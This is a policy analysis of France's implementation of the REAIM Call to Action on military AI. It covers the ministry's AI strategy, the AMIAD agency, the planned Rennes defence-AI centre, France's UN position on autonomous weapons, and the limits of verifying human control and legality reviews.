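| Oversight | Safeguards and human oversight, bearing in mind limits of time and capacity (12) | Studies of how crews use the screen in real and degraded conditions; a right to disagree with it |
| Knowing the limits | Enough understanding to know the system's limits, including bias in its data (13) | Training to recognise when detection is degraded, compromised or insufficient |
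| Reliance | Research, education and training on how far to rely on AI (13) | Training against over-reliance; crews keep the skills to fight without the system |
| Testing | Not covered in these paragraphs | Tests for a defined use, with new checks if the system or its use changes |
| Errors | Not covered in these paragraphs | Feedback from operators and a record of the type and context of errors |

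The opinion is more demanding than the two paragraphs of the Call, and a ministry that followed it would easily satisfy both. A short lesson on DeMAIA's limits and a soldier watching the screen might be enough for the Call. Under the opinion, someone would also have to find out whether a tired crew in a moving vehicle notices when the detector fails. The committee does not give an error rate for DeMAIA or report whether the system has had a legality review.

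The classification could also change without any change to the detector. If engineers connected it to a weapon that fired at marked targets within limits set by command, the result would be a SALIA, provided it had the required safeguards. The committee's 2021 conditions would then apply, but the requests in paragraphs 12 and 13 of the Call would stay the same.

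## Has France done what the Call asks?

France has done most of what outsiders can check, and it would probably have done much of it without the REAIM Call to Action. The requests that are easiest to check are for visible activity: a national framework (paragraph 19), shared practice and research (14 and 18), and continued dialogue (17). There is much less public evidence on human responsibility (6) and oversight (12), which matter more in a war.

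### A new strategy, mostly unpublished

France had a framework before the Call, but parts of the 2019 plan were running out by 2023. Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, updated the framework with an instruction of 18 January 2024, the "ministerial strategy for artificial intelligence", which he presented on 8 March 2024. The ethics committee described this as an expansion of the 2019 strategy, intended to speed up the use of AI in defence, in the French original of its 2025 opinion, *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*.

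The instruction does not seem to be public, but the ministry has released summaries, including a January 2025 press kit, *L'IA enjeux de défense*. The priorities given there are to coordinate AI projects, think ahead about uses and get them into service faster. The ministry counted more than 400 uses, from bare ideas to working systems. The press kit covers responsible use in one phrase, "trustworthy, ethical and secure" AI, then lists the challenges as independent access to the technology, computing power and organisation. The aims given for AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, include one that is closer to the Call, which is to design policies on evaluating AI and making it secure and reliable, particularly in weapons and accelerated decision-making.

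The unpublished successor to the ministry's 2019 strategy may well contain more. But in 2019 the ministry published a long account of its policy, including how it would analyse risk, and it has published nothing comparable about the successor. Paragraph 14 of the Call promotes understanding of national policy, and a foreign official seeking that understanding would still learn more from the 2019 strategy than from anything the ministry has published since.

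### AMIAD

The new strategy's main product is AMIAD, which began work on 1 May 2024. In *Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées*, Lecornu (2024) said he was creating it because France had to master AI itself to avoid depending on other powers. He compared the agency to the atomic energy commission that de Gaulle founded in 1945. He did not mention REAIM, ethics or the law of armed conflict.

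Some of the agency's responsibilities bear on the Call. According to the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024), its director is the ministry's technical authority on defence AI. A legal and ethics unit leads the ministry's thinking on those subjects with the legal affairs directorate, but it also supports purchasing, recruitment and partnerships. Another unit checks whether AMIAD's own products meet requirements, so the agency assesses its own work, as the ministry did under the 2019 strategy. That unit also sets the method for evaluating products from outside.

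AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told deputies at a hearing on 29 January 2025, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), that AMIAD had 105 people at its main site in Bruz, near Rennes, and was aiming for 300 experts in 2026. The minister had announced €1.8 billion for defence AI, but much of it stayed with the DGA, the procurement agency, which still runs many programmes, including the future combat drone. Good practice at AMIAD would therefore not show that the whole ministry follows it.

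Rondepierre also said that intelligence, tactical and logistics data were still stored separately under different classifications, and that finding technical solutions was his main task for 2025. The 2019 strategy was meant to deal with much of this problem by 2021.

France has clearly met paragraph 19 and gone beyond it by updating its framework. The update came 11 months after the Call, so the Call may have influenced it. But an expiring plan and Lecornu's worry about dependence explain the update well enough, and both date back to 2019.

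### The centre planned in Rennes

The best evidence on paragraphs 14 and 18 is the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID), which the ministry announced in November 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026) describes its task as developing common methods for evaluating and deploying military AI, sharing lessons from operations and making allies' systems work together. If one country's software informs another's decisions, both need to know how reliable it is and where it fails. The centre will not build AI for armies.

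France first planned a NATO centre of excellence, but NATO has frozen the creation of new ones, so France is going ahead without accreditation, which it hopes to get later. In October, La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) reported that the United Kingdom, Germany and Italy supported the centre, despite early American resistance. The French version, *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026), reported that NATO approval was still expected by Christmas.

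Representatives of 22 nations were due at a conference in Rennes on 19 and 20 November. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden announced there that they intended to join the planned centre, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). The United Kingdom was not among the four, despite its reported backing a month earlier. The participants still have to draft the founding texts, and a meeting in March 2027 is meant to turn intentions into commitments. According to Le Monde Informatique, the centre is due to open in summer 2027 with at least 34 staff, half of them French. Its funding was also not final in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026).

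For now, the centre is a plan to share practice, and it fits the Call only in part. The ministry says the centre is open to "like-minded nations" and should speed up their readiness to use AI in operations. That could help allies a great deal, but it does little for the developing countries in paragraph 15, or for understanding between rivals, where a misjudgement could be most dangerous. The choice of partners looks much more like the 2019 strategy than the Call. The ministry's statement, as The Express Tribune quotes it, does not mention REAIM.

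AMIAD also works with some of the outside partners named in paragraph 18. It has a research branch at the École polytechnique that publishes its work when security allows, and it partners with the French AI company Mistral AI. There is less evidence that civil society groups take part.

### Later summits and declarations

France has kept the promise in paragraph 17 to continue the dialogue. It endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit in September 2024, as did the United States but not China. Reporting for Reuters, Lee highlighted the Blueprint's point about keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, which concerns France directly because it has them. Four months after the summit, Rondepierre told deputies that France needed in-house capacity for AI related to nuclear deterrence, but he did not explain what that AI would do.

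The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, produced the Pathways to Action. REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, 12 fewer than the Call has. France and the United Kingdom are the only permanent members of the Security Council among them. The list also includes Austria, Hungary and Ireland, the three EU members that did not endorse the Call.

France has also backed two other non-binding texts. It was among the first endorsers of the US-led Political Declaration when the State Department launched a revised version in November 2023. That text is more specific than the Call, so endorsing it took France further. In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, France launched its own declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems.

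Here the Call, or at least the summit series it began, probably made a difference, because without REAIM there would have been no Blueprint or Pathways to endorse. France's willingness to take part was already part of its 2019 strategy.

### What the A Coruña text adds

The Pathways are much more practical than the Call. They are still an invitation, addressed to "all stakeholders, as applicable", so even the paragraphs that begin with "Ensure" create no duty. But they name things that a ministry either has or does not have. Here are the main additions, with what is publicly known about France:

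| The Pathways ask states to | Public evidence from France |
|---|---|
| Consider risk assessments before deployment, and update them (14) | The 2019 strategy describes a procedure; no assessments seem to be public |
| Test systems for defined uses (15) | AMIAD has a unit that checks its own products; no results seem to be public |
| Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons (16) | Already a treaty duty for France; no reviews seem to be public |
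| Keep audit trails and a way to report incidents (18) | The 2019 strategy provides for recording sensor data; nothing public on incidents |
| Designate a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer (21) | AMIAD's director is the technical authority on AI, which is not quite the same job |
| Share information on policies and review methods, and consider crisis communication (23) | The Rennes centre could share methods among its members |

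The Call to Action says in paragraph 12 that decision support systems should support human judgement, not replace it. In paragraph 11, it warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and names artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The Call contains no ban, deadline or reporting duty.

Some of the Call's wording resembles earlier French documents. In paragraph 15, the endorsers want testing requirements "proportionate to intended benefits and risks", and they want each system tied to defined uses for which it has passed testing. The ethics committee had recommended both a year earlier, in nearly the same terms. Paragraph 13 includes a structured training phase before operational use, which was also in the 2019 strategy. These similarities don't prove French influence. NATO's 2021 AI principles already included well-defined uses, so part of the overlap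 may have a common origin. But if there was influence between France and REAIM, the text suggests that at least some of it went from France to the summit.

### France's position on autonomous weapons

France's position at the UN has moved furthest since 2019, on a subject that the Call does not mention. In 2019 the government opposed a preventive ban on autonomous weapons and wanted a political declaration. By May 2024 it supported a binding treaty. Its submission, printed in Nations Unies' *Systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (2024), calls for an additional protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with two tiers:

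- **A ban** on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. France includes weapons that strike indiscriminately, whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate or control, or that cause unnecessary suffering. It also includes "fully" autonomous weapons, which escape human control and a responsible chain of command entirely.
- **Regulation** of "partially" autonomous weapons, which may detect, select and engage targets within a framework set by command. The rules could include legal reviews, risk assessments, training and sufficient human control.

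France also suggested a committee of independent technical experts to keep the treaty's members informed of new developments.

The French government had argued against a prohibition and now wants one in a treaty, which is a real change. But France gives up little, because the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons and those that cause unnecessary suffering, and Parly had renounced fully autonomous weapons in 2019. The line between the tiers is close to the one the ethics committee drew in 2021, so a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets within set limits would remain lawful if it met the conditions.

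In its submission to the same UN report, Fiji proposed a treaty that would go much further. It wanted to ban weapons designed to target people, as well as any that humans cannot meaningfully control. It also wanted to negotiate in the General Assembly, where small states have a voice and the talks could move faster. France preferred the weapons convention because its members include states developing military AI, and because it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns. There is a good argument for including those states, but under the convention's consensus rule, any one of them can block the protocol that France says it wants.

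In its submission, France told the UN that, to the extent humanitarian law requires it, humans must set a mission's limits in time, space and objectives, and approve any significant change to its parameters. These requirements are very close to the committee's conditions for SALIA, lethal weapons with autonomous functions. The conditions have therefore become part of France's diplomatic position, though the ministry does not seem to have published them as rules for its own forces.

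The Call probably did not cause any of this. France and six other European states had already proposed a two-tier approach in Geneva in July 2022, seven months before the summit in The Hague.

### Can anyone verify human control?

Rondepierre told deputies that commanders remain responsible, in line with paragraph 6, and that AMIAD must give them the means to exercise that responsibility. He said he would have failed in his mission if it did not, and that nobody in the ministry would agree to use a tool that commanders did not control.

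He then described two ways for command to decide on a strike by a drone or a remotely operated munition. A commander can approve the decision to fire, or command can give the machine a clear order beforehand that sets the conditions in which it may fire. He had in mind places where jamming cuts the radio link, and he said jamming was almost permanent in Ukraine.

The second method satisfies paragraph 6, since a commander gave the order and can answer for it. It fits less well with paragraph 12, on human oversight, because all of the oversight happens before launch. If civilians arrive after the link fails, nobody can call the drone back. The method also fits poorly with France's submission to the UN, under which humans should keep the ability to check a system's reliability while it is deployed. A drone that cannot change its own limits would still comply with the rule on approving changes,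 but a commander with no link cannot check the drone's reliability. Rondepierre was explaining how such decisions could work, and he did not say that French forces use this method.

He was also more confident than the evidence justifies. He said it was an illusion to think that the technology escapes its makers, and that engineers know "very exactly" what effects their system has. The ministry had admitted in 2019 that existing safety methods did not suit neural networks, and France and the other A Coruña endorsers listed explainability among the unsolved difficulties.

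Legality reviews are the most important gap. Article 36 requires France to conduct them but not to publish them. Rondepierre did not think AI undermines the reviews, but he said it changes the kind of evidence they need. He is probably right. Repeated firing shows how widely artillery shells scatter, but software that has learned from examples may do well in every test and still fail on a street unlike any in its training data. The public cannot see whether French reviewers now ask for different evidence, or whether a review has ever stopped or changed a system.

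The ethics committee wrote that DeMAIA, the detector for armoured vehicle crews, detects equipment or people. The ministry says in its press kit that it detects enemy military vehicles. Identifying whose vehicle it is requires much stricter testing than finding a vehicle, because a mistake could lead a crew to fire on its own side. The public descriptions do not make clear which of these DeMAIA does.

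The same problem will be more serious for Pendragon, a project led by AMIAD. The Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026) calls it an "autonomous combat unit" without explaining which functions are autonomous or what a human must approve.

Parliament is better placed than the public to check how AMIAD applies its ethical approach. Rondepierre said that if deputies asked about a particular system, he could give them concrete evidence of how the approach had been applied, and he offered to provide some classified details outside the public hearing. Deputies could test this offer by asking for the evidence on Pendragon.
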